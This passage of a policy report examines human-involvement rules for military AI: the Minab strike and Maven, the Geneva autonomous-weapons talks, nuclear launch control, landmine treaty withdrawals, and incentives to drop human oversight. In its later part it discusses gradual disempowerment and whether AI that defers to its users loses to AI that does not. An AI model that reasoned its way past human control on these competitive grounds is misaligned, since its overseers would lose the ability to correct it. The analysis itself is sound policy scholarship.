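The officials who described the Pentagon investigation blamed the strike on several smaller failures: the outdated intelligence, the rush to finalise targets, the cuts to civilian protection and too much reliance on Maven. Some staff had expected the software to flag old or contradictory information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Zee News also reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided by itself to attack the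 school.

The investigators' full report was still unpublished in September 2026, and the officials spoke anonymously. They said AI contributed by speeding up the process and giving people false confidence, but the basic error was in a record that people had made before Maven had a role in the campaign. That record could have led to the same strike without AI.

More review time would have helped only if the reviewer had looked beyond that database entry, because someone who spent ten minutes rereading it would still have approved the strike. A reviewer who spent two minutes looking at a recent satellite image might well have asked why a military compound had a football pitch with bright walls around it.

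Nobody from the civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. The officials attributed this to the cuts and to a decision to leave the teams out of planning. They said it was unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, so commanders could skip them without a waiver.

The law of war still applied to the Minab school strike. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. A White House spokeswoman said the body behind the mission had achieved nothing for human rights (Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*).

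### When reviewers defer to the machine

In the accounts from Gaza and Iran, people deferred to the systems in different ways. The officers who spoke about Lavender say they accepted its output. Some Central Command staff inferred from the absence of a warning in Maven that someone or something had checked the data. Palantir thought checking the data was the government's job.

Haste probably makes both worse, since a reviewer can agree with a computer in a second but may need an hour to find a reason to disagree. Tiredness adds to the problem. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) note in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* that fatigue and mental overload slow drone pilots' reactions and cause wrong decisions. This supports giving machines more of the work, but it is also a reason to doubt that an exhausted reviewer will catch their mistakes.

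This evidence is suggestive but not very strong. It comes from anonymous insiders, some of whom may prefer to blame software for decisions they or their superiors made. None of it compares the same reviewers with and without time pressure.

Armies could fairly easily measure how much reviewers defer to the system. If 10% of a list of 1,000 targets is wrong, a careful reviewer should reject about 100, and one who rejects five has missed at least 95. An army could also add known false targets to the list and count how many the reviewers approve. Reviewers' rejection rates are public for the European airline-passenger checks, but not for Lavender or Maven.

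After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that look for inconsistencies and reasons to disqualify a target. These functions have reportedly caught some anomalies. Machines can be good at this tedious job, but the new functions may also strengthen the belief that the software will notice whatever people miss.

### The military case for human judgment

Apart from the law, the most practical reason soldiers have to want people involved is the risk to their own side. In September 2026, an expert told UNN in *Without GPS and constant communication* that a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself could develop an error on the way and threaten friendly troops or civilians. He expected operators to remain necessary in the medium term, at least to guide the drone to the right area before it searches for targets.

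Both armies in Ukraine also use inflatable tanks and fake artillery as decoys, and an autonomous weapon that attacks one is wasted. Decoys fool human operators as well as software, so it is often safer to have both a person and a computer check the target, if they tend to make different mistakes.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues from experience that close combat on the ground requires judgments about intention and context, which computers cannot make. A child crouching by a road, for example, may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. In 2009 Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers through a 27-hour battle in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

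Ramos's story supports the other side almost as well, because human judgment failed that day despite good information and excellent soldiers. He accepts that AI might have flagged a contradiction in time. He wants a person to make the decision using information from machines.

Ramos's next action supports his view better. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. An army can question, retrain or punish an officer, and others can learn from the officer's account. An army can also investigate a drone's software, but only if somebody recovers the drone, and the V2U destroys itself when it works properly.

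Having people select targets also lets commanders control what their weapons are used for and keep attacks tied to a plan. A drone that attacks the first truck it recognises may use up a warhead that the commander wanted for a fuel depot, or start a fight before the infantry is ready.

Mistakes also do political damage. The Minab strike led to a war-crimes finding and months of pressure from Congress, and a government that cannot explain who checked a target will find it harder to keep allies and public support. Even an army with little concern for foreign civilians therefore has a reason to check its targets.

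These arguments are strongest for planned strikes and for fighting among civilians. They are much weaker for shooting down a missile over open water, where there is little that could be mistaken for a target and no time to deliberate. Ramos himself concedes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

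## Rules between rival states on autonomous weapons, nuclear launch and landmines

No authority can impose a human-involvement rule on every army, so a state that adopts one avoids a competitive disadvantage only if its rivals also adopt it and follow it. Governments have tried to agree on limits for autonomous weapons, nuclear launch and landmines, with quite different results.

### The Geneva talks and the consensus rule

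The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new measure, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains. An adopted protocol binds only the states that later consent to it.

The consensus rule has the advantage of keeping the main military powers in the talks. Singapore's delegate argued in September 2026 that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building autonomous weapons stayed out of it, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

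It also lets a few states block everyone else. At the previous review conference, in 2021, the parties sent the subject back to an expert group after resistance from Russia, the United States and others. Switzerland, speaking also for Germany, complained that some countries were abusing the rule, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. The parties' 2025 annual meeting followed a shortened format without a general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

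In 2023 the parties gave the expert group three years to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group held 30 days of formal meetings on these elements. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly called on the parties to work towards completing them "with a view to future negotiations".

### The draft before the final session

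The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over lethal autonomous weapons. Under the draft, states would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. A weapon could not change its mission significantly without a person's involvement, and it would need either a way to be switched off in time or a way to disable or destroy itself. A person would also have to assess the legal obligations, particularly as they applied to the effects of the weapon's targeting functions.

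The December draft did not expressly require anyone to verify each target. Like the Pentagon's directive, it let a commander exercise judgment before the weapon found a target.

The chair circulated a new version in July 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, described this version in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). One paragraph listed specific measures for human judgment and control. Another required the weapons' operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

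The ICRC urged states to keep all this and add two limits. One would ban autonomous weapons that a person's "presence, proximity or contact" can trigger, wording close to the landmine treaty's definition of a mine. The other would restrict the weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank stays a military object, but a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be full of civilians by the time a weapon reaches it.

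### What disappeared in September 2026

The last session ran from 31 August to 4 September. On the Thursday, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented a revised draft from which he had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. He then moved the paragraphs on human control to an informal meeting that evening, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists no formal session for Friday morning, so much of the decisive bargaining took place off the public record.

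The best-known account of that bargaining is from the Washington Post. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays the Post's report that the American and Russian delegations forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement that people review targets selected by AI. Glavcom adds that the Post relied on three people familiar with the closed meetings. They described about 15 hours of amendments from the two delegations and said each had roughly ten lawyers, twice as many as other countries had, so smaller delegations could not keep up.

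Other evidence supports much of this account. Austria's delegate later complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the table at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. It lists what the final report lost:

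- references to the design and development of the weapons
- ethical considerations
- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability
- coverage of international law beyond humanitarian law

The list does not mention human verification of targets. The Post may have had better sources for the closed meetings, and the requirement may have been added to the text after December. Or its sources may have been describing the human legal assessment in the December draft, which is less strict than a duty to check every target. The claim that a verification requirement was removed therefore rests on one newspaper's anonymous sources, while several delegations confirmed other deletions on the record.

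Brazil's delegate said that the words "reliability", "predictability" and "traceability" had been in every previous version of the text, but they had already gone in and out of it before the final night. They were absent from the December draft, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* notes that participants asked for their return.

The final report still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, and contains measures to support them. Italy's delegate said people exercise this control "directly or indirectly", which could allow weapons that nobody supervises after launch. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgment in practice.

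The chair explained on the last day that the definition of an autonomous weapon is based on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. According to the United Nations transcript, the definition also distinguishes a "specific group of targets" from a general category, much as the Pentagon's directive does, and it has the same weakness once a formation scatters.

### The reasons the objecting states gave

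The American delegate called the remaining work "a technical exercise" and said the text should state existing law accurately and not present anything else as law. That is a fair concern, because countries belong to different treaties. The United States and Türkiye, for example, are not parties to the 1977 protocol that sets out many of the rules on attacks. Türkiye stated for the record that the words "control" and "human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant human control of a weapon.

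Washington also objected more broadly to a binding treaty. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reports that the United States preferred something like guidelines because humanitarian law already governs warfare. A senior diplomat said the American position had hardened over the previous six months. Washington formally asked at least six countries for support, though one diplomat took the requests as a sign that it was trying to reach consensus.

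Russia told the preparatory meeting for the review conference that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. It accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes, which would make a commitment to human control almost impossible to break.

None of these arguments is openly about losing ground to a rival. India came closest when it asked others to recognise that states face different "security realities". Delegations may be hiding a fear of rivals behind legal arguments, but the American delegation may have had another motive. The Pentagon's own AI principles, which apply to its autonomous weapons, include traceability and reliability. If the delegation wanted those words out of the Geneva text, the difficulty of meeting those principles is unlikely to have been the whole reason. It may have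 objected to other countries gaining a say in how the United States meets them.

### The decision of November 2026

The review conference, held from 16 to 21 November, gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The conference did not authorise negotiations on a binding treaty.

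Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed immediate negotiations on binding rules. Khaama Press reports that about 100 countries wanted such rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. According to the Greek news site InfoCom, some formal sessions had been cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. A diplomat from a country that favoured new law called the result disappointing but said it "could have been much worse".

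The new mandate is a modest advance on the old one because it requires the group to develop an instrument and address its legal status. But every state still has a veto, so a state that dislikes the result in 2028 can block it and will have been free to develop weapons in the meantime.

### Promises of human control over nuclear launch

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's account. China's account included the same point. The statement created no legal duty, set up no inspections and did not define human control.

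Britain, France and the United States had promised more in a joint paper for the 2022 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They said they would keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters because a president who gives the order in person may be acting on a warning that nobody has checked. Britain's defence AI policy of the same year also promises human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times.

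The defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. The act attaches no penalty to this policy. A 2023 bill by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would have denied funding for any autonomous launch system without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it. The Senate committee's draft of the 2027 act would turn the policy into a prohibition.

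None of these governments had publicly withdrawn its commitment by the end of 2025. Only the American statute is a binding rule in this report's sense, and it stands until Congress changes it. The others are political commitments, which a new president or prime minister can drop without anyone's permission.

Russia had made no equivalent promise by then, although an American official had publicly urged Russia and China to make one in May 2024. Russia's nuclear doctrine, published in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. That implies that a human decides, but it does not rule out a system that acts if the president is dead. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, reminded Donald Trump of the "Dead Hand", a Soviet system built for roughly that situation.

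Outsiders cannot verify any of these commitments. Satellites can count missile silos but cannot show what software connects a warning to a launch order. No nuclear power would let a rival inspect that software, since the inspection could help the rival disable it. Even a full inspection might not show whether a state had kept its commitment. An officer with four minutes to act on a computer's assessment is formally in control, but an inspector would have to judge whether that was enough human involvement.

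### Why a state might keep the nuclear rule alone

A state has a strong reason to keep people in charge of nuclear launch whatever its rivals do, because it would suffer if its own machine made a mistake. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system warned of five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. Petrov had no power to launch, and his superiors might also have concluded that the alarm was false. But an automatic system that launched on the satellite warning would have started a nuclear war, and the American response would have destroyed much of the Soviet Union.

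Even a very reliable system poses a large risk over time. If an automatic launcher had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of firing by mistake, the chance over 30 years would be about 3%. A rival's decision to automate adds a second machine that could fail and does not reduce the risk from the first.

Automation also gains little for a state whose weapons can survive an attack. A submarine at sea can retaliate hours or days later, so its government can wait to find out whether a warning was real. If both rivals have such weapons, neither needs a treaty to keep humans involved, as in the two-rival example when both sides value human involvement highly enough.

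The argument is weaker for a government that expects to lose its leaders and communications in the first minutes of an attack. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), the American defence analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that faster and stealthier missiles might leave a president too little time to respond, and that the United States should consider an automated response system.

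According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet planners in the 1980s considered a fully automatic nuclear launch system but built one that kept people in it. Once the leadership had activated the system, called Perimeter, it checked for nuclear explosions and for loss of contact with commanders, then left the final step to a small crew in a bunker. The planners kept this human role even though they had a fierce rival, little time and no treaty on the subject. Hoffman's account relies heavily on former insiders, so it is less certain evidence about the system Russia has now.

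### The landmine treaty as a human-involvement rule

A soldier chooses where to lay an anti-personnel landmine, but whoever steps on it weeks or decades later sets it off, with no human decision to fire at that moment. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Convention, prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of these mines. It does not prohibit a similar device that a soldier detonates by remote command after seeing the target. In practice, the treaty therefore requires a human decision for each explosion, although it was written mainly to stop mines from killing civilians after wars end.

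The treaty came about because the parties to the CCW, who decide by consensus, could agree in 1996 only on tighter restrictions on mines. Canada then invited the states that wanted a ban to negotiate one elsewhere, and more than 160 states joined the resulting treaty. Campaigners now see this process as a model for autonomous weapons, and InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials want states to prepare to negotiate on those weapons outside the CCW too.

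Russia, China and the United States never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Because France and Germany both joined, neither was at a disadvantage against the other, but they were not going to fight each other anyway. Finland was still at a disadvantage against Russia if it gave up its mines.

### The withdrawals of 2025

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They argued that the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed more freedom to defend the alliance's eastern edge. Finland, which shares a border of about 1,340 kilometres with Russia, announced in April that it also intended to leave. All five governments said they would continue to respect humanitarian law.

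A party that withdraws under Article 20 must give six months' notice and explain its reasons. The Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026.

Their military argument is serious. Mines slow an attacker and let a small army hold a long border, and the war in Ukraine had shown how much they could delay an offensive. Critics reply that anti-vehicle mines and remotely detonated devices remain legal, and that the defenders' own civilians will have to live among the mines their army lays. A defending government bears part of that harm, which gives it some reason for restraint even outside the treaty.

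Norway also borders Russia, though for only about 200 kilometres, and it stayed in the landmine treaty. Its foreign minister regretted Finland's decision to leave and warned that weaker commitments would make it easier for warring groups elsewhere to use mines. Proximity to a rival therefore did not by itself determine whether a state left. Norway's shorter border, in difficult Arctic terrain, may have made the ban easier to keep, and Norway had also helped create the treaty.

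### Ukraine's claim to suspend the treaty

Article 20 also provides that if a state is in an armed conflict when its six-month notice period ends, its withdrawal takes effect only when the conflict ends. The war clause in the ILO's 1919 convention on working hours does the reverse, allowing governments to suspend the convention's rules during a war. The drafters of the mine treaty wrote their clause because they expected armies to want mines most during a war.

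As a side effect of the clause, a government that fears an invasion has to leave while it is still at peace, because it may be too late once the fighting starts. The five withdrawing states did this.

President Zelensky approved Ukraine's withdrawal from the mine-ban treaty in June 2025, but it could not take effect during the war, so in July Ukraine notified the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty's operation. It pointed out that Russia had never accepted the ban and was using mines on a huge scale, which left Ukraine at a disadvantage. The United States had begun supplying Ukraine with anti-personnel mines in late 2024.

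The mine treaty has no suspension clause, so Ukraine relied on the general law of treaties, which allows a state to suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. The rule applies only if the parties did not foresee the change, and if the change affects an essential basis of their consent and radically transforms what the treaty still requires of them.

Several other parties objected, and they have the better legal argument. The treaty bans mines "under any circumstances" and forbids reservations. Its drafters foresaw that a party at war might want to leave, and Article 20 bars withdrawal during war. That bar would achieve almost nothing if the party could suspend the treaty at once.

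Ukraine can reply that the treaty's drafters did not foresee an invasion on this scale by a nuclear power outside the treaty. This argument is strong morally, since the rule now restrains the victim and not the attacker, but weaker legally, because every party knew when it joined that Russia might stay out. No court has decided the question, and the other parties can do little under the treaty to enforce their view beyond asking for explanations or sending a fact-finding mission.

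### Cost, verification and self-interest

| Rule | Cost of complying if a rival does not | Can outsiders check? | Reason to keep it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of autonomous weapons | High where jamming or speed prevents approval; low for planned strikes | Partly, from captured weapons; software can change overnight | Avoiding attacks on friendly troops, wasted weapons and escalation |
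| Human control of nuclear launch | Low if the weapons can survive a first strike | Hardly at all | Avoiding an accidental nuclear war |
| Ban on anti-personnel mines | High on a long border with a stronger army; low elsewhere | Fairly well, through declared stockpiles and mines found in the ground | Protecting its own civilians and land after a war |

Verification does not seem to decide which of these rules last. States left the mine ban treaty even though others could check compliance fairly well, and as far as anyone knows they still keep people in charge of nuclear launch, which is harder to verify. Verification helps little when the rival is not a party to the treaty, because good evidence that Russia uses mines only confirms the reason for leaving.

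Each side's own interest in the rule fits the pattern better, but the nuclear evidence is weak because observers could not tell a secret breach from compliance. The mine ban has been tested harder, and most of its members have kept to it, though few of them face an army like Russia's.

Autonomous weapons fall in between because "human control" covers steps that restrict armies to very different degrees. Requiring a pilot to steer a weapon all the way to its target is a serious handicap near a jammer, but limiting where and for how long it may search is a much smaller one. The Geneva drafts mostly concerned the less restrictive steps. Rival states might accept a text limited to those steps even if they didn't trust each other much, and their armies could partly check compliance by examining captured weapons.

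Ukraine's position shows how much a state's willingness to accept limits on weapons depends on who else is bound. While it claimed to have suspended the mine ban, Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, which cites the Guardian. Ukraine depends heavily on AI-guided drones, so such a protocol could weaken its military considerably. But Russia takes part in the CCW talks and could join the protocol, whereas it has never accepted the mine ban.

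## Does strong competition explain where the rules give way?

The claim that human-involvement rules hold only where competition is weak rests on an argument with four steps:

1. People make some tasks slower or less effective than a machine would be alone.
2. An actor that drops them gains on rivals that keep them.
3. A legislature can remove this gain among the firms it governs by binding them all, but no authority can bind rival states.
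4. States therefore exempt the fields that decide their relative power, such as defence and intelligence.

The conclusion about exemptions is the hardest to establish because it concerns governments' motives, and a government can have several reasons for exempting its army.

### Where the argument comes from

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give one of the fullest versions of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and states have served people fairly well because they depended on people's work, and that this will change as AI replaces that work, even if no AI tries to seize power. They expect firms that "maintain strict human oversight" to fall behind, and states that rely on people for defence to fall behind states that give AI more power. The law also makes people more expensive, since employers must give human reviewers a minimum wage and a safe workplace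 and have no comparable duties to machines.

Kulveit and colleagues offer a theory about incentives. They do not test it on laws that require human involvement, and it does not show that any government exempted its army for competitive reasons. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques this scenario and a similar one, points out that both assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. That is a large assumption, because people who are losing influence may use what they have left to interrupt that progress.

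The AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano described a related idea in 2019, which he called the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from game theory. In some games an extra move never hurts, so if the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move, copy that strategy and also win. Both players can't win, so the second player has no such strategy.

Christiano's version is about people competing with AI systems that don't share their goals, not about military exemptions. It assumes that people with a similar share of resources, helped by AI that does what they want, can copy whatever such a system does to gain influence. They would then keep a similar share of influence over the long-run future. He treats this as an approximation and lists ways it could fail.

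His assumption still helps show how a human-involvement rule can put an actor at a disadvantage. An army that must have a person approve each attack cannot copy a rival that has stopped doing so. But people might stay in control by setting the aims and limits and leaving individual actions to the machine. Critics doubt that this would be competitive either, because an AI that defers to its users' mistakes may lose to one that does not.

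### How decisive a small lead is

The two-rival example can show when the temptation to drop people becomes hard to resist. Its numbers are purely illustrative: capability is 100 with full automation and 90 with people involved, whom each rival values at 2 points. The basic version splits the 100-point prize in proportion to capability, but a contest formula can give more weight to a small lead:

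A's share = a^m / (a^m + b^m)

Here a and b are the rivals' capabilities, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, takes the formula from the economist Gordon Tullock and notes that the result can be a share of the prize or a chance of winning all of it. At m = 1, the split is proportional to the rivals' capabilities. As m grows, the stronger side takes almost everything.

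Suppose A and B have agreed to keep people involved, which gives each of them 52 points, and A then automates in secret.

| m | A's points after breaking the rule | B's points while keeping it | Expected punishment needed to deter A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.6 | 49.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 55.2 | 46.8 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 62.9 | 39.1 | 10.9 |
| 10 | 74.1 | 27.9 | 22.1 |

The expected punishment is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If B has one chance in five of noticing the breach, the penalty must be about 3 points at m = 1 and about 111 points, more than the whole prize, at m = 10.

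When the contest is more decisive, a smaller loss of capability is also enough to make a breach worthwhile. At m = 1, A gains from a breach only if keeping people involved reduces its capability by more than about 7.7%, but at m = 10 a reduction of 1% is enough. An army that expects a slight lead to decide a battle may therefore drop a human check that barely slows it down.

The result reverses if people improve performance, for example by catching errors. Suppose they raise capability from 100 to 105. An actor that breaks the rule then gets 48.8 points at m = 1 and 38.0 at m = 10, compared with 52 for keeping it. Actors would keep the rule without enforcement, and their incentive to do so grows as the contest becomes more decisive.

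Other formulas give different numbers. Hirshleifer also examined one based on the difference between the two sides' efforts instead of their ratio. He thought it suited conflicts with refuges and poor information, in which the weaker side does not lose everything. Under that formula, two rivals may both choose to spend nothing, which cannot happen under the ratio formula. The table may therefore overstate the temptation in some conflicts, although a more decisive contest makes a lead more valuable under either formula.

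### Why inspection is difficult

B's chance of noticing a breach depends partly on whether A lets inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that an inspection must reveal enough to show compliance, but not so much that the inspecting side gains a military advantage. In their model, if inspectors could learn only whether a state was complying, rivals could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. But real inspectors also see a base's layout and weak points.

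Iraq is one of their cases. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States therefore never got the assurance it wanted and invaded in 2003.

The negotiations over medium-range missiles in the 1980s ended better. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower inspections. The United States had devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type without revealing the details of other missiles made there.

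Coe and Vaynman chose their cases for variety, so the cases show that the problem is widespread but not how many failed agreements it explains.

The problem looks severe for human control of weapons. Inspections have to be more intrusive if a capability is small, quick to deploy or similar to civilian technology, and software is often all three. The code that makes a missile wait for approval may be only a few lines long. An inspector who read the surrounding code could learn how the missile recognises targets and how to fool it. The army could also change the code after the inspector left.

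*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) makes a similar point about data centres. Inspectors can measure how far a nuclear plant has enriched its uranium, but they would find no physical trace showing whether a computation was permitted. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that limits on military AI will be even harder to verify than limits on biological weapons, partly because developers can change the technology so quickly. States also don't want to restrict valuable civilian uses of the same technology, a dilemma examined in *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023).

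*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies Coe and Vaynman's theory to AI and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. It argues that an agreement to control the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, has better prospects because a race to build it would be self-defeating. As with nuclear launch, states may accept a limit more readily if breaking it would endanger them too.

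Even a state that detects a breach may not punish it. In a paper sceptical of arms control, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, claims that Washington is usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The record of two other treaties gives this some support. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), no state has ever used its right under the Chemical Weapons Convention to demand a challenge inspection, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification and a history of notorious violations. Diplomatic protest and public exposure are punishments too, but they probably don't outweigh a decisive military advantage.

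### Four objections

Jurisdiction alone can explain the EU's exclusions, since the EU treaty leaves national security to the member states. One reply is that states kept this power because their survival depends on it. That is plausible but hard to test.

Governments with authority over both civilian and military matters are more informative. The US government has this authority, but its civilian AI safeguards still leave out national-security systems. Russia's draft AI law also exempts defence and security. A lack of jurisdiction doesn't explain these exclusions, though secrecy or an influential defence ministry might. Britain has the same authority and did apply rules on automated decisions to its intelligence services, but with a weaker test than the police face and a wide exemption. Because of the objection, the AI Act's exclusion can't be used as evidence for the competition argument,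 but the objection does not refute that argument.

A second objection is that exempt bodies often have their own rules requiring human involvement, such as the Pentagon's weapons directive. This refutes the idea that exempt fields have no rules. It is a weaker objection to the claim that their rules are easier to loosen, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive but a bank cannot rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR. Even that claim has exceptions, since Homeland Security's civilian waiver goes further than the Pentagon's.

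Civilian rules also fail, through delays such as the EU's or reviews that exist only on paper. These failures weaken competition as an explanation, although they are consistent with the claim that rules hold only where competition is weak, since rules could fail anywhere under that claim. If civilian and military rules failed equally often under otherwise similar conditions, competition would not explain where they fail.

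Supporters of the competition explanation can reply that civilian firms also compete, but rivalry does not explain Homeland Security's broad waiver and probably does not explain the EU's delay. To test it, researchers would have to count how many rules survived in a large set of civilian and military ones. We found no such count.

The strongest objection is that some rules hold under intense rivalry. As far as outsiders know, the nuclear powers still leave launch decisions to people. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the weapons convention whose members cannot agree on autonomous weapons also has a protocol on blinding lasers. Russia, China and the United States have all joined that protocol. The protocol bans a weapon and does not require human involvement, so it is only an analogy, but it shows that rivals can accept a common limit.

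Defenders of the competition argument can reply that states lose little by following these rules. An army that may not blind its enemies has many other ways to fight, and a state with missile submarines can wait before it retaliates. That may be true, but then the claim is only that rules give way where competition is strong and keeping people involved is also a significant disadvantage.

The revised claim is more plausible, but its supporters could dismiss any evidence against it by saying that every surviving rule causes little disadvantage to those who follow it. To avoid this, they need to estimate the disadvantage before they know whether the rule survives. The hit rates of drones with and without automatic guidance are the right kind of evidence, though the published figures are rough.

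### The cases compared

The table applies the revised claim to the main cases. These are not a sample but cases that left public records or caused disputes, so quiet successes and secret failures are probably missing. The ratings are judgments, and reasonable people could disagree with several of them. Some rows cover military practices rather than rules because no binding rule required the human step.

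| Case | Competition | Cost of human involvement | Verifiability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU review of airline-passenger matches | Weak | Low | Good; reviewers keep records that courts can examine | Held |
| EU limits on automated credit decisions | Moderate, but one rule binds all lenders | Moderate | Fair; applicants can complain and sue | Held, and a court extended them to credit scores |
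| Homeland Security's bans on decisions based solely on AI | Weak | Low to moderate | Poor | An official can now waive them |
| British craft rules from 1915 | Strong, between states at war | High while skilled men were scarce | Good; unions could watch the workshops | Suspended, then restored for a year |
| Steering attack drones all the way to the target near jammers | Very strong | High | Fair, from captured drones | Giving way as automatic guidance spreads |
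| Steering long-range drones onto refineries | Very strong | Low | Fair, from wreckage | Mostly kept |
| Careful checks of targets in Gaza and Iran | Strong | Low to moderate, given enough staff | Poor | Reportedly rushed or incomplete |
| Human decision to launch nuclear weapons | Very strong | Low if the weapons can survive a first strike | Very poor | Held, as far as outsiders know |
| Landmine ban in states bordering Russia | Strong | High on a long border | Fairly good | Five states left; Norway stayed |

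The outcomes follow how much human involvement hindered operations more closely than how strong the competition was. Where competition was strong and human involvement was a serious hindrance, governments or armies mostly dropped it. They kept it for refinery strikes and apparently for nuclear launch, where competition was just as strong but human involvement was less of a hindrance.

Homeland Security doesn't fit this pattern, because it faced no pressure from a rival when it made its bans easier to lift. The target checks in Gaza and Iran don't fit it either, because armies reportedly rushed work that they could have staffed properly. The officials involved may have overestimated the burden of checking, or valued speed more than accuracy.

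Verifiability has no clear relationship with the outcomes, but nine cases are too few to rule out an effect. Cost appears to matter, but it is hard to rate fairly when the outcome is already known, so this finding needs to be tested on cases rated before their outcomes are known.

### Possible remedies

A legislature could narrow an exclusion so that it covers military operations but not equipment design. Systems would then need a working way for people to stop them, but the army would decide when to use it. This would be most useful for peacetime intelligence work, where a delay of minutes often does little harm. It would be much harder for weapons, because even a small loss of performance matters if a slight lead decides the battle. In the EU, national parliaments would probably have to make this change.

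Expiry dates put the burden of justifying an exception on the people who want it to continue. The Pentagon's waiver of senior review has no time limit. A one-year limit, for example, would force officials to justify it again. But renewal can become routine. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 40 years later.

An expiry date is also of little use if nobody can still review cases when the suspension ends. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms and workers stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over. An agency that suspends human review would need to keep some reviewers trained, perhaps by having them check a random share of cases. That costs money, but it also lets the agency measure the machine's errors.

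Congress already requires notice of waivers under the weapons directive. It could also require the Pentagon to publish the number of waivers each year, with their general reasons and durations. This would help voters see whether officials had begun to call waivers urgent when they were merely convenient, and help researchers compare waivers with a rival's advances. It would not reassure the rival, who has little reason to trust the figures. If even the number would reveal a new weapon, the Pentagon could publish it after a delay.

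Requiring agencies to report waivers may also change behaviour, since an official who must explain a decision is likely to think harder about it. But agencies could avoid reporting by writing broader exclusions, which require no waivers. A reporting duty should therefore cover changes to the rule as well as individual exceptions.

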